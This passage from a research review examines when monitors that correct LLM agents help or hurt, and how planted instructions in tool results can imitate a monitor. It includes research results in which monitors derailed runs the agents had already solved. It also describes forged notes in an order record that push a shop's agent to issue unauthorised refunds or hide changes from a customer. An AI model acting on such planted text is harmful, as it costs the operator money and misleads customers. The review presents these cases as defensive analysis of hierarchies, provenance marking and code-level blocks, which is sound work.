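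*AgentTether* provides indirect evidence that corrections depend on a good diagnosis. When the researchers removed the component that had learned what normal runs look like, the system still wrote guidance and intervened, but it repaired only 23 of the 83 failed banking tasks. The complete system repaired 49, and blind retry repaired 22. Overall, corrections based on a poor diagnosis neither helped nor hurt much compared with blind retry.

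### Over-correcting

Too many corrections can make an agent avoid an action that its task requires. In the 13 banking tasks that live intervention helped to repair, AgentTether added an average of 11.3 notes per task to tool results. In the 3 tasks that intervention hurt, the average was 29.3, and more of the notes were warnings about calls that change records. The researchers found that when warnings kept appearing around a necessary change, the agent might make a new plan instead of making the change.

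In the shop, this could happen if the monitor objected to `update_address` because the agent hadn't confirmed the shipping status, and again because the new address lacked a postcode. Each objection might be reasonable, but together they could lead the agent to conclude that it shouldn't change the address at all.

Three tasks are too few to establish the cause. A run that is already going badly will set off more warnings, so the high count may be partly a result of the failure. The count is still a useful sign of trouble because the monitor can track it during the run. If the monitor has flagged the same call on the same order several times, either it or the agent has probably misunderstood the task, and asking the support worker is more likely to help than another reminder.

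## When correction raises task success and when it lowers it

A monitor can rescue a run that was going to fail, but it can also spoil one that was going to succeed. To measure the net effect, the shop could run the same tasks with and without its monitor and sort them by outcome. Suppose it does this with 1,000 address corrections and gets these invented results:

| | Fails with the monitor | Succeeds with the monitor |
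|---|---|---|
| Fails without it | 20 | 30 |
| Succeeds without it | 19 | 931 |

The monitor recovers 30 tasks and disrupts 19, so the agent completes 11 more tasks than it did alone. Three rates give the same result:

```
p = failure rate without the monitor  =  50 / 1,000  =  0.05
r = recovery rate                     =  30 / 50     =  0.60
d = disruption rate                   =  19 / 950    =  0.02

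change in success  =  p·r − (1 − p)·d
                   =  0.05 × 0.60 − 0.95 × 0.02  =  0.011
```

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, use this formula to decide whether an agent should have a monitor at all. The change is positive only if p·r is greater than (1 − p)·d, which rearranges to:

```
p  >  d / (r + d)
```

For the shop, the threshold is 0.02 / 0.62, or about 3.2%, and the agent fails more often than that. But if the monitor disrupted 4% of the good runs instead of 2%, the threshold would be about 6.3% and the shop would complete 8 fewer tasks than without a monitor. When an agent is reliable, nearly all its runs are good ones that the monitor could disrupt, so even a low disruption rate matters.

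The formula gives every failure the same weight, which may not suit the shop. A parcel sent to the wrong house might cost £30 to put right, while an address left unchanged might cost £3 of the support worker's time. Preventing 30 misdirected parcels would then save £900, and leaving 38 addresses for her to change by hand would cost £114.

Recovery and disruption rates also partly reflect chance, because an agent may fail a task on one run and solve it on the next. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of solving each task, and the shop runs it twice on the same tasks with no monitor. On average, the second run would solve 80% of the tasks that failed in the first and fail 20% of those that succeeded, giving a recovery rate of 80% and a disruption rate of 20% even though nothing was corrected. The net change is still right on average, because the gains and losses cancel out (0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 ×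 0.2 = 0).

### A pilot on household tasks

Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating the three rates in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before using a monitor. They tried this on ALFWorld, a simulated house in which an agent does chores by typing commands. The agent, Qwen-3-8B, failed about 89% of the 50 pilot tasks. The monitor recovered about 12% of the failures and disrupted about 56% of the successes:

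```
threshold          =  0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56)          ≈  0.82
change in success  =  0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56     ≈  0.045
```

The failure rate was above the threshold, so the formula gives a gain of about 4.5 points. The monitor made more than half of the otherwise successful runs fail, but it still produced a net gain because there were so few of those runs.

In the full run, with 202 tasks and three attempts at each, the best version of the monitor raised success by 2.8 points, from 5.8% to 8.6%. The pilot also pointed to a gain, but a larger one. Its recovery and disruption rates would imply a gain of about 8 points at the full run's baseline failure rate of 94.2%. One likely reason for the gap is that the agent solved only five or six of the 50 pilot tasks in each run, too few to estimate the disruption rate well. The researchers treat the 2.8 points as evidence of direction only,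 because their test could reliably detect only differences of about 4 points or more.

### An accurate critic that did harm

The monitor in these tests was a critic, a 0.6-billion-parameter language model that estimates how likely a run is to fail. Vasudev and colleagues trained it on 7,636 steps from two other test sets: HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, and GAIA, whose tasks require web searches and other tools.

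The critic's AUROC was 0.94, measured on 1,372 samples from only 21 tasks. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen sample from a failed run gets a higher failure score than one from a successful run, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the harness intervened, up to three times per run. It did so in one of two ways. Under "rollback", it undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again. Under "append", it let the action stand and added a warning that the action might lead to failure. The researchers ran each with and without an adjustment for the critic's overconfidence, which makes four versions:

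| Test set | Agent | Success alone | Best of four versions | Worst of four versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (100 questions) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA (30 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
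| ALFWorld (202 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

No version helped on HotPotQA or GAIA, and MiniMax-M2.1 lost about 26 points on HotPotQA even with the best version. The critic's accuracy made little difference. With Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, intervening when the critic predicted failure gave 51% success, and intervening equally often but at random gave 49%.

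In every run that the monitor spoiled, the agent had reached the right answer on its own within its first two steps. One question asked which star of the television series *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the answer immediately, but the monitor objected, so the agent began to search. The monitor then objected to the search too, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax-M2.1 left 3% of the HotPotQA questions unanswered when it worked alone and 46% when it worked with the monitor.

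Preventing the monitor from intervening during the first two steps recovered 2 to 3 points. But on ALFWorld, where early corrections were useful, a version that intervened only after the fifth step eliminated Qwen-3-8B's entire gain. Waiting would also be risky in the shop, because the agent may have changed the wrong address by its second call.

More detailed feedback didn't reliably help. When the agent's own model wrote a message about the flagged action, Qwen-3-8B's score on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it reached alone. MiniMax-M2.1's score fell further, from 36.7% to 24.7%. The template for these messages included an instruction to try a different approach, which is bad advice for an agent that already has the right answer.

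Vasudev and colleagues also estimated what a perfect critic could achieve by intervening only in runs that were going to fail. Its disruption rate would be zero, so the formula reduces to p·r. On HotPotQA, the gain would be 7.7 points for Qwen-3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax-M2.1. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would gain the same models 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points, respectively. Running a task twice works for answering questions, but the shop can't process a refund twice and keep the better outcome.

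The study's counts of recoveries and disruptions are less reliable than its success rates. An appendix lists 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions for GLM-4.7 on HotPotQA and GAIA together, which would be a clear net gain, but no version of the monitor raised GLM-4.7's success on either test set. This discrepancy makes it hard to check the claim that differences in recovery and disruption rates explain the results across models.

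### Do better corrections escape the problem?

The researchers acknowledge that they tested only two interventions, both deliberately simple, with a small critic on three test sets. The critic's size is probably the least important of these limitations, because a critic with 14 billion parameters predicted failure no better than the small one, although the researchers never used it to intervene in live runs. A larger critic of this kind would also produce only a probability, and the agent can't work out from a probability what to change.

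The simplicity of the interventions matters more. The ceiling of 4 to 8 points is p·r, which implies that these interventions would rescue only 11 to 18% of failing runs even with perfect timing. A correction that identifies the mistake could raise r and therefore the ceiling. MENTOR's messages, which name the broken rule and the missing call, raised success in most tests. AgentTether's written diagnoses also repaired many more failed tasks than blind retries did.

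Still, specific messages don't always help, since neither ToolPulse's nor StateMirror's led agents to solve noticeably more tasks.

### Learning where to step in

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured how a correction affects a run at each step except the last. They recorded 1,864 runs by two agents, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. They then replayed each run up to each of those steps, inserted a message and let the agent continue to the end. Doing this with each of four kinds of message produced about 82,000 alternative endings.

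The messages were more detailed than a plain warning:

- The agent's own reflection on what the task still required.
- A critique from a second agent that had checked the work in a copy of the environment.
- A next action chosen by a stronger model.
- A diagnosis and next steps, followed by notes on mistakes the agent had made in other tasks.

When they arrived at a random step in runs that had succeeded, all four lowered the average score, by up to 14 points for Gemma 4 and 32 points for Qwen3.6.

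Corrections often helped most at a different step from the one where the agent went wrong. In recoverable runs of AppWorld, a set of tasks on simulated phone apps, the first error usually came in the last third of the run, but corrections helped most in the middle. Measures of the agent's uncertainty could identify runs that were likely to fail, but the measures that did this best were no better than others at finding the best step to correct.

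The researchers therefore trained a monitor, VoS, to predict the gain from a correction at each step, using 14 measures of uncertainty. It sends the diagnosis with next steps only if the predicted gain passes a threshold. The threshold limits the share of successful runs that receive a correction, with a target of 5% to 30% depending on the setting.

The table shows success when VoS acted during the run. The last column subtracts the change that came from simply re-running the agent from the same step without a message:

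| Test set | Agent | Alone | With VoS | Gain from the message (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Gemma 4 | 69.0% | 73.6% | 5.1 |
| AppWorld | Qwen3.6 | 65.5% | 66.6% | −0.1 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma 4 | 74.5% | 82.6% | 4.9 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.6 | 52.5% | 71.1% | 15.7 |

On WebShop, where the agent buys products in a simulated store, scores rose by 5.9 and 3.1 points before that subtraction.

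In the ALFWorld results, correction raised the success rate of agents that failed only 26 to 48% of the time, below the 82% threshold from the earlier pilot. It helped because the monitor used a different correction and didn't intervene in most of the successful runs. The 82% threshold therefore doesn't hold for household tasks in general, and it has to be measured again for each combination of agent, task and correction.

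VoS would be hard for the shop to copy. It needs the agent's token probabilities, which aren't available for many commercial models, and a new set of replayed runs for each agent and kind of task.

*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a narrower correction. The researchers made an agent's information out of date or incomplete partway through an ALFWorld task, using Qwen3-14B as the agent. The harness could then "refresh" by looking again and adding the current state to the agent's context. In the shop example, this would be a second `get_order` call after a colleague had edited the order. The researchers ran each task with and without the refresh from the same state, so luck in the earlier steps couldn't affect the comparison.

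They used these pairs to train a monitor that predicts success with and without a refresh. It gives possible harm its own weight:

```
value of a refresh  =  (1 − a)·b  −  w·a·(1 − b)

a = predicted chance of success without a refresh
b = predicted chance of success with a refresh
w = weight on harm
```

Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.7. With w = 1, the value is 0.28 − 0.18 = 0.10, which favours a refresh. With w = 2, it is 0.28 − 0.36 = −0.08, so the monitor would not intervene. In 300 test runs, the monitor raised success from 70.3% to 73.3%, a gain of nine runs, and never interfered with a run whose information was correct. However, the researchers planted the errors, and naturally occurring ones might be harder for the monitor to detect.

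### How often to inspect a run

A monitor that uses a language model needs a lot of compute to examine every call in a long run, so it has to choose when to check. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested the timing of these checks on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from Python projects. GPT-5-mini solved 145 of them without a monitor, and the researchers then ran it again with one that gave advice at fixed intervals.

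The agent solved 24% of the issues it had previously failed when it got advice every 3 steps, and 14% when it got advice every 15 steps. Whatever the interval, it still solved at least 88% of the issues it had solved before. In the formula, p is 0.52 and d is at most 0.12, so the net gain is at least 6.7 percentage points with advice every 3 steps and at least 1.7 with advice every 15. Some of these changes would have happened in a second attempt even without advice.

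Cadence, the monitor they went on to build, adjusts the interval during the run. It first inspects the agent at step 5. If the run is going fairly well, it lets the proposed action go ahead, adds advice and lengthens the interval by two steps. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, it discards the action, has the agent write a new one and resets the interval to 5 steps. For instance, if Cadence let the actions at steps 5 and 12 go ahead, it would next inspect the agent at step 21.

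The table compares versions of the monitor, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and GPT-5.2 as the monitor:

| Monitor | Issues solved | Tokens per issue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 1.42 million |
| Advice every 5 steps | 34.0% | 1.75 million |
| Cadence | 42.3% | 1.03 million |
| Cadence's two responses, every 3 steps | 45.7% | 1.18 million |
| Cadence's two responses, every 5 steps | 42.0% | 1.20 million |
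| Cadence's two responses, every 7 steps | 33.3% | 1.03 million |
| Cadence's timing, advice only | 35.0% | 1.11 million |
| Cadence's timing, replacement only | 38.0% | 0.99 million |

The adaptive timing mostly saved tokens, since a fixed interval of 5 steps solved almost as many issues. Being able to replace a bad action seems to have mattered more. In one case, the agent had put a fix in the code for standard deletions, but the bug was in a separate, faster route. Cadence blocked the submission and pointed the agent to the faster route, and the agent then solved the issue.

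The gains were smaller with better agents:

| Agent | Solved alone | Solved with Cadence | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.0% | 42.3% | 25.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 37.7% | 52.7% | 15.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 48.3% | 53.0% | 4.7 |

The formula predicts this direction, since a better agent has fewer failures to recover. But GPT-5-mini's gain is smaller than its failure rate alone would suggest. One possible reason is that it finished in fewer steps, so Cadence inspected it less often. Another is that GPT-5.2 is much stronger than Gemini 2.5 Flash and may have been supplying the repairs. Testing GPT-5.2 alone would help settle the question, but the main comparisons don't include that test.

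Vasudev and colleagues argue that the main limit is how well an agent acts on a correction. Wang and colleagues examined 284 failures with Cadence and found a more even split between the monitor and the agent. They attributed 58% to the monitor, usually because it misdiagnosed the problem or gave poor advice. In another 39%, the agent carried out good advice incompletely, and in 3% it ignored good advice.

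In 8% of the failures, the run ended before the first inspection. With Cadence's default settings, a run to correct an address would also end before the first inspection, so the shop would do better with a lightweight static check on every call.

### Matching the remedy to the failure

A correction can also fail because the problem needs a different remedy. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (Jin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared remedies in nearly 900,000 runs on nine test sets, changing the model, its written instructions, the harness or the budget of steps and tokens one at a time. The remedy closest to a correction in a tool result was a harness setting that returned error messages to the agent and allowed up to three retries.

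The researchers labelled the causes of failures before looking at which remedies worked. The table shows how much better the matching remedy did than the average of the others, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Cause of failure | Matching remedy | Advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Execution error, such as a failed tool call | Better harness | 9.6 (4.8 to 13.9) |
| Missing knowledge or poor reasoning | Stronger model | 64.5 (58.7 to 70.2) |
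| Procedural error, such as a skipped check | Written instructions | 3.8 (−5.7 to 14.5) |

In about 60% of the comparisons, no remedy led to success. Switching to a stronger model rescued the most runs for every cause, but that replaces the agent instead of correcting it.

Error messages helped mainly when the failure produced a visible error. On SQuAD, a test of answering questions from a passage, the harness rescued 77% of failures with a visible error and 1% of those without one. Nearly all of these rescues only fixed the format of the answer. In another test, an agent made a payment without meeting a required condition. The payment tool reported no error, so the harness had nothing to return to the agent. Written instructions that included the missing check did help.

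The refund for the late parcel is the same kind of failure, so the shop's monitor has to produce the error itself.

Returning genuine errors never lowered the score by 5 points or more across 96 comparisons, and it used hardly any extra tokens. This fits the formula, because a successful run usually contains few errors to report, so the harness has little chance to disrupt it. A warning based on a predicted failure, however, can arrive in any run, including one that is going well.

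Written instructions could lower scores much more when they had been optimised for a different model. A set optimised for Qwen3.5-9B cut GPT-5.6 Sol's score on one group of questions from 62.0% to 13.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol still included a correct answer in most of its responses, but it filled the answer field with a worksheet. Error feedback didn't help, because the worksheet was in a valid format.

A program that chose a remedy separately for each task reached about 40% success, compared with 45% for the best fixed combination. Similarly, when Li and colleagues let their monitor choose among the four kinds of message, it did slightly worse on average than when it always sent the diagnosis with next steps.

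Predicting which failures the harness could repair didn't help much either. Jin and colleagues predicted this with an AUROC of 0.945, but when they used the richer harness only after a failure, success rose from 41.6% to 42.1% and token use rose by 68%.

A pilot was more useful for choosing one setting for a group of tasks. After trying two models on 20 tasks from each test set, the researchers used the stronger model only where it had scored higher. This gave 57.4% success, compared with 53.5% for always using GPT-5.6 Sol, and cost 36% less. The same kind of pilot did not help when they used it to decide whether to return error messages.

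### Testing a monitor on each type of call

A small pilot can reveal a collapse like MiniMax-M2.1's, but not a gain of a few points. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that 100 questions with three attempts each could reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more. If the shop's agent fails 5% of the time, a pilot of 50 tasks would contain two or three failures, too few to estimate a recovery rate. Even if the monitor turned none of the pilot's successes into failures, its true disruption rate could be as high as 6%.

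Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, get more information from each run by having the harness randomly choose whether to send each proposed tool call for review or run it directly. They then compare final outcomes to estimate the effect of reviewing each type of call. In the shop tasks from tau-bench, review raised success for several types of order-handling call. In ToolSandbox, another set of tool-use tasks, the effect varied by agent and by the ability a task tested.

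A test like this could show the shop that reviewing `update_address` is worthwhile but reviewing `get_order` only causes delay. The shop would have to interpret the results carefully, though, because the value of reviewing one call depends on what happens to later ones. Reviewing an agent's first attempt at a refund achieves little if the second attempt goes through unchecked. Sawarni and colleagues can also estimate the effect of reviewing every call of a given type, but this requires further assumptions about how the effects of review vary. The design lets about half of all calls run without review, so the shop should run the test on a copy of its database, without issuing real refunds.

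## Who may give an agent instructions through a tool result

Parties other than the monitor can also put text in a tool result. When the shop's agent calls `get_order`, it reads whatever the customer, the courier and the warehouse staff have typed into the record. One of them could imitate the monitor in a delivery note and tell the agent to issue a refund. That would be an indirect prompt injection, an instruction that a third party plants in material an agent reads through its tools.

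The difficulty for anyone who corrects agents this way rests on four premises:

1. A correction in a tool result is an instruction.
2. A planted instruction reaches the agent by the same route.
3. An agent that follows corrections because of their wording will also follow a planted instruction with similar wording.
4. An agent trained to ignore instructions in tool results may ignore corrections too.

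Each of the four has exceptions, and the available remedies use them. Without those exceptions, the shop would have to either let strangers steer its agent or prevent its own monitor from doing so.

### What a correction asks the agent to accept

Many corrections contain no order at all. The shop's monitor might return any of these:

| Correction | What the agent has to accept |
|---|---|
| "`issue_refund` did not run." | A fact about its last call |
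| "The task covers only the delivery address." | A reading of the request, which it can check against the support worker's words |
| "Tell the customer about the new address." | A step that the request doesn't mention |

The agent has to take the monitor's word only for the message to the customer, and only if the shop's standing instructions don't already call for that message. Luo and colleagues similarly limited the reminders they used in training. They kept a reminder only if something visible in the run triggered it, and rejected any that invented a new requirement. An agent can follow such a reminder without giving the monitor any authority, because the user's request already supports it.

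It also matters whether a correction asks the agent to do more or less. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, requires an agent to stay within an agreed scope that only the original user or developer can change. A note in a tool result therefore can't authorise a refund. A note that tells the agent to drop a refund needs less trust, because it asks for nothing outside the scope. A forged note of this kind could still do harm, for example by telling the agent not to contact the customer, so that she wouldn't find out somebody had changed her address.

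False facts can steer an agent too, so phrasing corrections as facts doesn't remove the danger. The agent has to rely on some of what it reads in an order record to find out whether the parcel has shipped. If someone falsely writes in a delivery note that the shop has already agreed to a refund, the agent may pay it without having followed any instruction.

### One label for the whole result

*When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the roles in OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's interfaces into three levels, with system text at the top, user text in the middle and tool text at the bottom. OpenAI and Google return tool results as separate items. Anthropic returns them inside user messages, in blocks marked as tool results, but they still count as tool text.

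If the monitor adds its note below the order record, one label covers both the note and anything a stranger wrote in the record, so the correction and a planted instruction reach the agent in the same way. This is less true when the harness sends the correction as a separate message, because the application sets that message's role, and text inside an order record can't change it.

A refusal is harder to classify. When the monitor blocks `issue_refund`, it writes the entire result, so none of the text comes from a third party. But another company's tool could run normally and return a result that looks just like a refusal.

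### Do agents obey the wording alone?

*Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) tested open models on an instruction by itself and then with a contradictory instruction elsewhere in the context. Scores dropped most in a language-detection test, where Qwen3-4B fell from 95.8 to 4.5 and Llama 3.1 fell from 100.0 to 0.6. Training the models to rank their sources raised the scores under contradiction to 70.7 for Qwen but only 15.2 for Llama.

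More capable models also respond to a message's role. In one comparison by He and colleagues, GPT-5.5 refused a risky request that arrived as tool text, but carried out the same request when the harness presented it as a user message. This is only one case, and in the run where it refused, the model had also inspected the code involved, but the comparison suggests that a message's role can matter as much as its wording.

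An agent that relies on the harness's labels to decide which instructions to follow is harder to steer with instructions placed in a tool result. But its safety depends on those labels being correct, and a harness can mislabel tool text when it rebuilds the context for a new model call.

### How OpenAI ranks the sources of instructions

Developers train models to rank their sources of instructions. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) describes an instruction hierarchy as the rule for which instruction prevails when instructions from sources of different priority conflict. Wallace and colleagues proposed the first version in 2024, ranking the system message first, the user second and tool results last, according to *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI later added a developer role between the system and the user. For the shop's agent, the shop is the developer and the support worker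 is the user.

OpenAI released a new edition of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need to understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found the ranking, which OpenAI calls the chain of command, "fundamentally unchanged", so the detailed rules in the 2025 edition are probably still a good guide.

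Those rules give tool results no authority by default. The agent should treat any instruction in them as information. However, a higher-ranked instruction can delegate authority to a tool result, sometimes without saying so. A programmer who asks for a new feature normally wants the agent to follow the project's README file. In other cases, the agent has to judge how relevant and how risky the instruction is:

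| Instruction in a tool result | What the agent should do | In the address task |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly unrelated to the task | Ignore it | A delivery note asks the agent to recommend a website |
| Clearly intended and low in risk | Follow it | The order system asks for postcodes in capitals |
| Possibly intended, but with serious side effects | Ask the user | A staff note says to refund late parcels |
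| Anything else | Make a best guess and report it | The order system asks for a county, which the request leaves out |

A reminder that the task covers only the address is low-risk and, if the agent can tell where it came from, clearly intended. The shop can make its intent clearer by saying in its standing instructions that a monitor may send corrections, which the agent should follow.

Delegated authority has limits, though. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the model to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but someone has tampered with the page. The model should notice that some of the instructions weaken security, and ask before acting. An agent that treated the shop's monitor the same way would accept a reminder to tell the customer, but would question an instruction to pay a refund.

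Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports, citing OpenAI's change log, that the new edition also includes guidance on supporting human oversight and correction. Mowshowitz adds that the model should report any evidence of compromised oversight. The guidance on correction should help a genuine monitor, but it may also give the model more reason to act on a forged correction. Reporting compromised oversight is only a partial safeguard, because the agent first has to recognise the forgery. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave as the document describes.

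Anthropic has a related ranking for Claude, which He and colleagues describe as explicitly non-strict. That presumably leaves more to the model's judgement when sources conflict.

### What a ranking can't settle

Guo and colleagues write the ranking as a rule about sets of responses. It starts with every possible response and takes the sources in order, from the highest rank to the lowest:

```
B(i)  =  B(i−1) ∩ C(i)     if the two sets have a response in common
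      =  B(i−1)            otherwise
```

C(i) is the set of responses that obey source i, and B(i) is the set still allowed after the agent considers that source. The agent therefore follows a lower-ranked instruction unless doing so would break a higher-ranked one.

Suppose the shop's standing instructions forbid sending a customer's details to anyone else, and the support worker asks only for the new address:

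| Text in the tool result | Compatible with the higher instructions? | What the rule implies |
|---|---|---|
| Planted: send the customer's details to a stranger | No | Ignore it |
| Planted: refund the delivery charge as well | Yes | Follow it |
| From the monitor: don't refund anything | Yes | Follow it |

The agent can change the address and pay the refund without disobeying anyone, so the rule does not block the planted refund. The Model Spec is stricter because it bars the agent from pursuing goals that its instructions neither state nor logically require.

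The support worker can also make the planted refund instruction conflict with her request by writing "correct the address and change nothing else". This fits the tests by Qu and colleagues, in which Claude Code stopped going out of scope once requests stated what the user permitted, although those tests included no planted instructions.

Adding more levels wouldn't by itself solve this. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and treats breaches near the top as the most severe, such as a tool result overriding the platform's safety rules. A planted instruction to issue a refund breaks no safety rule, so it would presumably count as a minor breach or none, even though the refund costs the shop money.

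### Does this training make agents ignore corrections?

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple tasks with a high-ranked rule, such as keeping a PIN secret. A second model wrote lower-ranked messages meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, and could test and revise its drafts. A short program then graded each of GPT-5-Mini's responses.

A model could do well at this by refusing anything that mentions a password. The researchers therefore included harmless tasks that only look forbidden, and counted refusal as failure:

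| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to the ranking, average of 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Keeping to the ranking when people adapt their attacks | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Harmless tasks like those in training | 79% | 100% |
| Harmless tasks from another test set | 91% | 90% |
| Chat responses preferred to those of OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |

The training made the model much harder to manipulate without making it refuse much more often, although its chat responses became slightly less popular. The trained model also reached the top score on an internal test of prompt injection against agents. But the attacks in that test were fixed, and *AutoDojo* showed that a defence can stop every fixed attack and still fail against rewritten ones.

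These tests don't settle whether the model would follow a monitor's note, because doing a harmless task is different from accepting guidance in a tool result. The MENTOR results are more direct evidence. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, both from companies that have adopted rankings, completed more tasks when MENTOR put corrections in their tool results. A ranking evidently doesn't stop an agent from using corrections that fit its task. But nobody planted instructions in those tests, so they don't show that an agent can follow genuine corrections while rejecting forged ones.

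Better tests would have the agent make its own calls. *IH-Benchmark* points out that an earlier test set, IHEval, supplies tool calls and results written in advance. An agent that has just proposed a refund and had it refused might respond differently from one that reads about someone else's proposal being refused.

A small model may disregard corrections already in its context, and Luo and colleagues trained theirs to follow reminders for this reason. Giving the monitor more authority would probably make little difference to a model with this problem.

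### Putting the correction outside the tool's output

One remedy is to keep the monitor's reminders separate from the tool's output. In their runs with reminders, Luo and colleagues always placed the reminder after the tool result, never inside it. A stranger who can write in an order record can't write there. They also removed each reminder after one step, which reduces the harm a mistaken one can do.

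The harness must still give the separate message a role. Bui found that agents followed reminders more often when they were sent in the user's role, but that role also gives the text the support worker's authority. This is risky if the monitor is a language model, because its advice may quote part of a planted delivery note, and the harness would then deliver a stranger's words as if the support worker had typed them.

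Mislabelled text can mislead a monitor as well as an agent. He et al. describe an automatic reviewer that rated an action high-risk but allowed it because the record appeared to show that the user had approved it. A monitor that writes in the user or system role should therefore use fixed wording and leave quoted material in the tool result.

### Marking where the text came from

Another remedy is to mark the untrusted text. OpenAI advises developers to put outside material in blocks for untrusted text where available, and otherwise in a structured format such as JSON or XML. Both formats require escaping, which means replacing any character that could end the block early. If the delivery note is inside such a block, the word "Monitor:" at its start is still part of the customer's data.

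The shop could also mark genuine corrections with a random code, different for each run, which would be much harder to forge than a plain label. The harness would put the code in the standing instructions and repeat it in every correction. Someone writing a delivery note the day before couldn't know it. But the agent might reveal the code by copying a correction into a message, and the protection would depend on a language model noticing when the code is missing or incorrect.

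A digital signature would be stronger, but only ordinary software could verify it reliably, so the harness would have to check it and remove unsigned corrections before the model read them. The harness can also record where each piece of text came from, so that the monitor doesn't have to rely on labels in the context. AgentArmor similarly traces the source of each argument.

### Repeating the user's task

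A third remedy is to repeat the user's request after every tool result. AgentDojo tested this in 2024 and found that attacks succeeded less often but remained common. Task Shield later included the user's instructions in its feedback.

Repeating the request avoids much of the problem of authority. If the harness puts "Correct the delivery address on order 4417" in the user's role, it attributes to the support worker only what she wrote. The model also sees the task again just after any planted text. But the planted text stays in the context, and the agent may still follow both the request and the planted instructions.

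Repeating a vague request also doesn't add detail to it. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* explains that an agent should fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling side effects. An agent that read "sort out order 4417" ten times still wouldn't know whether a refund is one of those details. If the support worker changes her request, the harness has to repeat the new version.

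### Blocks that don't depend on belief

The strongest protection is to stop the call in code. OpenDev, the coding agent that Bui describes, has five layers of safety. The first is written guidance to the model. The others are limits on which tools an agent can see (only tools that read, in planning mode), approval rules, checks inside the tools, and hooks that can block a call. The layers are meant to be independent, so that one can fail without weakening the others, but Bui doesn't report a test of this.

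If the shop removes `issue_refund` from the agent's tools for this task, a forged note about a refund can't cause a payment. This also changes what is at stake when the agent decides whether to believe a correction:

| | The agent follows text that looks like a correction | The agent ignores such text |
|---|---|---|
| No block in code | Genuine corrections work, but a forged one can cause a refund | Forged corrections fail, but nothing stops a refund the agent decides on itself |
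| Refunds blocked in code | Genuine corrections work, and a forged one can misuse only the permitted tools | No refund goes out, but the agent may not finish the task |

With the block in place, the correction only has to help the agent finish its task. A shop can tolerate an agent ignoring some of its advice, as long as the agent doesn't pay out money on a stranger's instructions.

Even with only the permitted tools, a forged correction could make the agent send the parcel to the wrong house with `update_address` or disclose the customer's details with `send_message`. The shop can reduce this risk by making `update_address` accept only the address in the support worker's request and `send_message` accept only the customer number on the order. It can't restrict everything the agent writes this way, because code can check a message's recipient more easily than whether the message is true.

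A block is also only as independent as whatever triggers it. If the trigger is a judge model that reads the same order record as the agent, a forged note in that record could mislead the judge.

### Tool providers with something to sell

A legitimate company, as well as a criminal, can plant an instruction in a tool result. Suppose the shop adds a courier company's tracking tool, and each result for a late parcel ends with advice to rebook it with the courier's express service. The agent should ignore this advice, because the support worker asked only for a new address and the tool result has no authority to add a purchase.

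The courier may have more influence through the tool's description because, as OpenAI explains, a system or developer message lists the tools and their documentation. So the courier's sales advice could rank higher in the description than in a result. The shop should read descriptions from outside companies before using them, and again whenever they change.

The hardest steering to catch contains no instruction. If the support worker asks for the cheapest way to resend a parcel, the courier's tool might list only the courier's own services. The agent would then choose the cheapest of these, following the request as well as it could. Ranking instructions can't help, because the tool steers the agent by leaving out other options. Under OpenAI's rules, the agent should consider how trustworthy a tool and the company behind it are, but it would need a second source of prices to notice the omission.

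Model developers can have the same conflict of interest. OpenAI bars its models from seeking revenue for OpenAI or any other provider of language models. In its example, a user with simple needs and little money asks about a paid plan, and the model should point out that the free plan may be enough. The rule doesn't mention couriers or other tool providers, but the same section forbids the model from adopting goals that its instructions don't entail, which should also rule out seeking sales for those providers.

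### When the operator's correction works against the user

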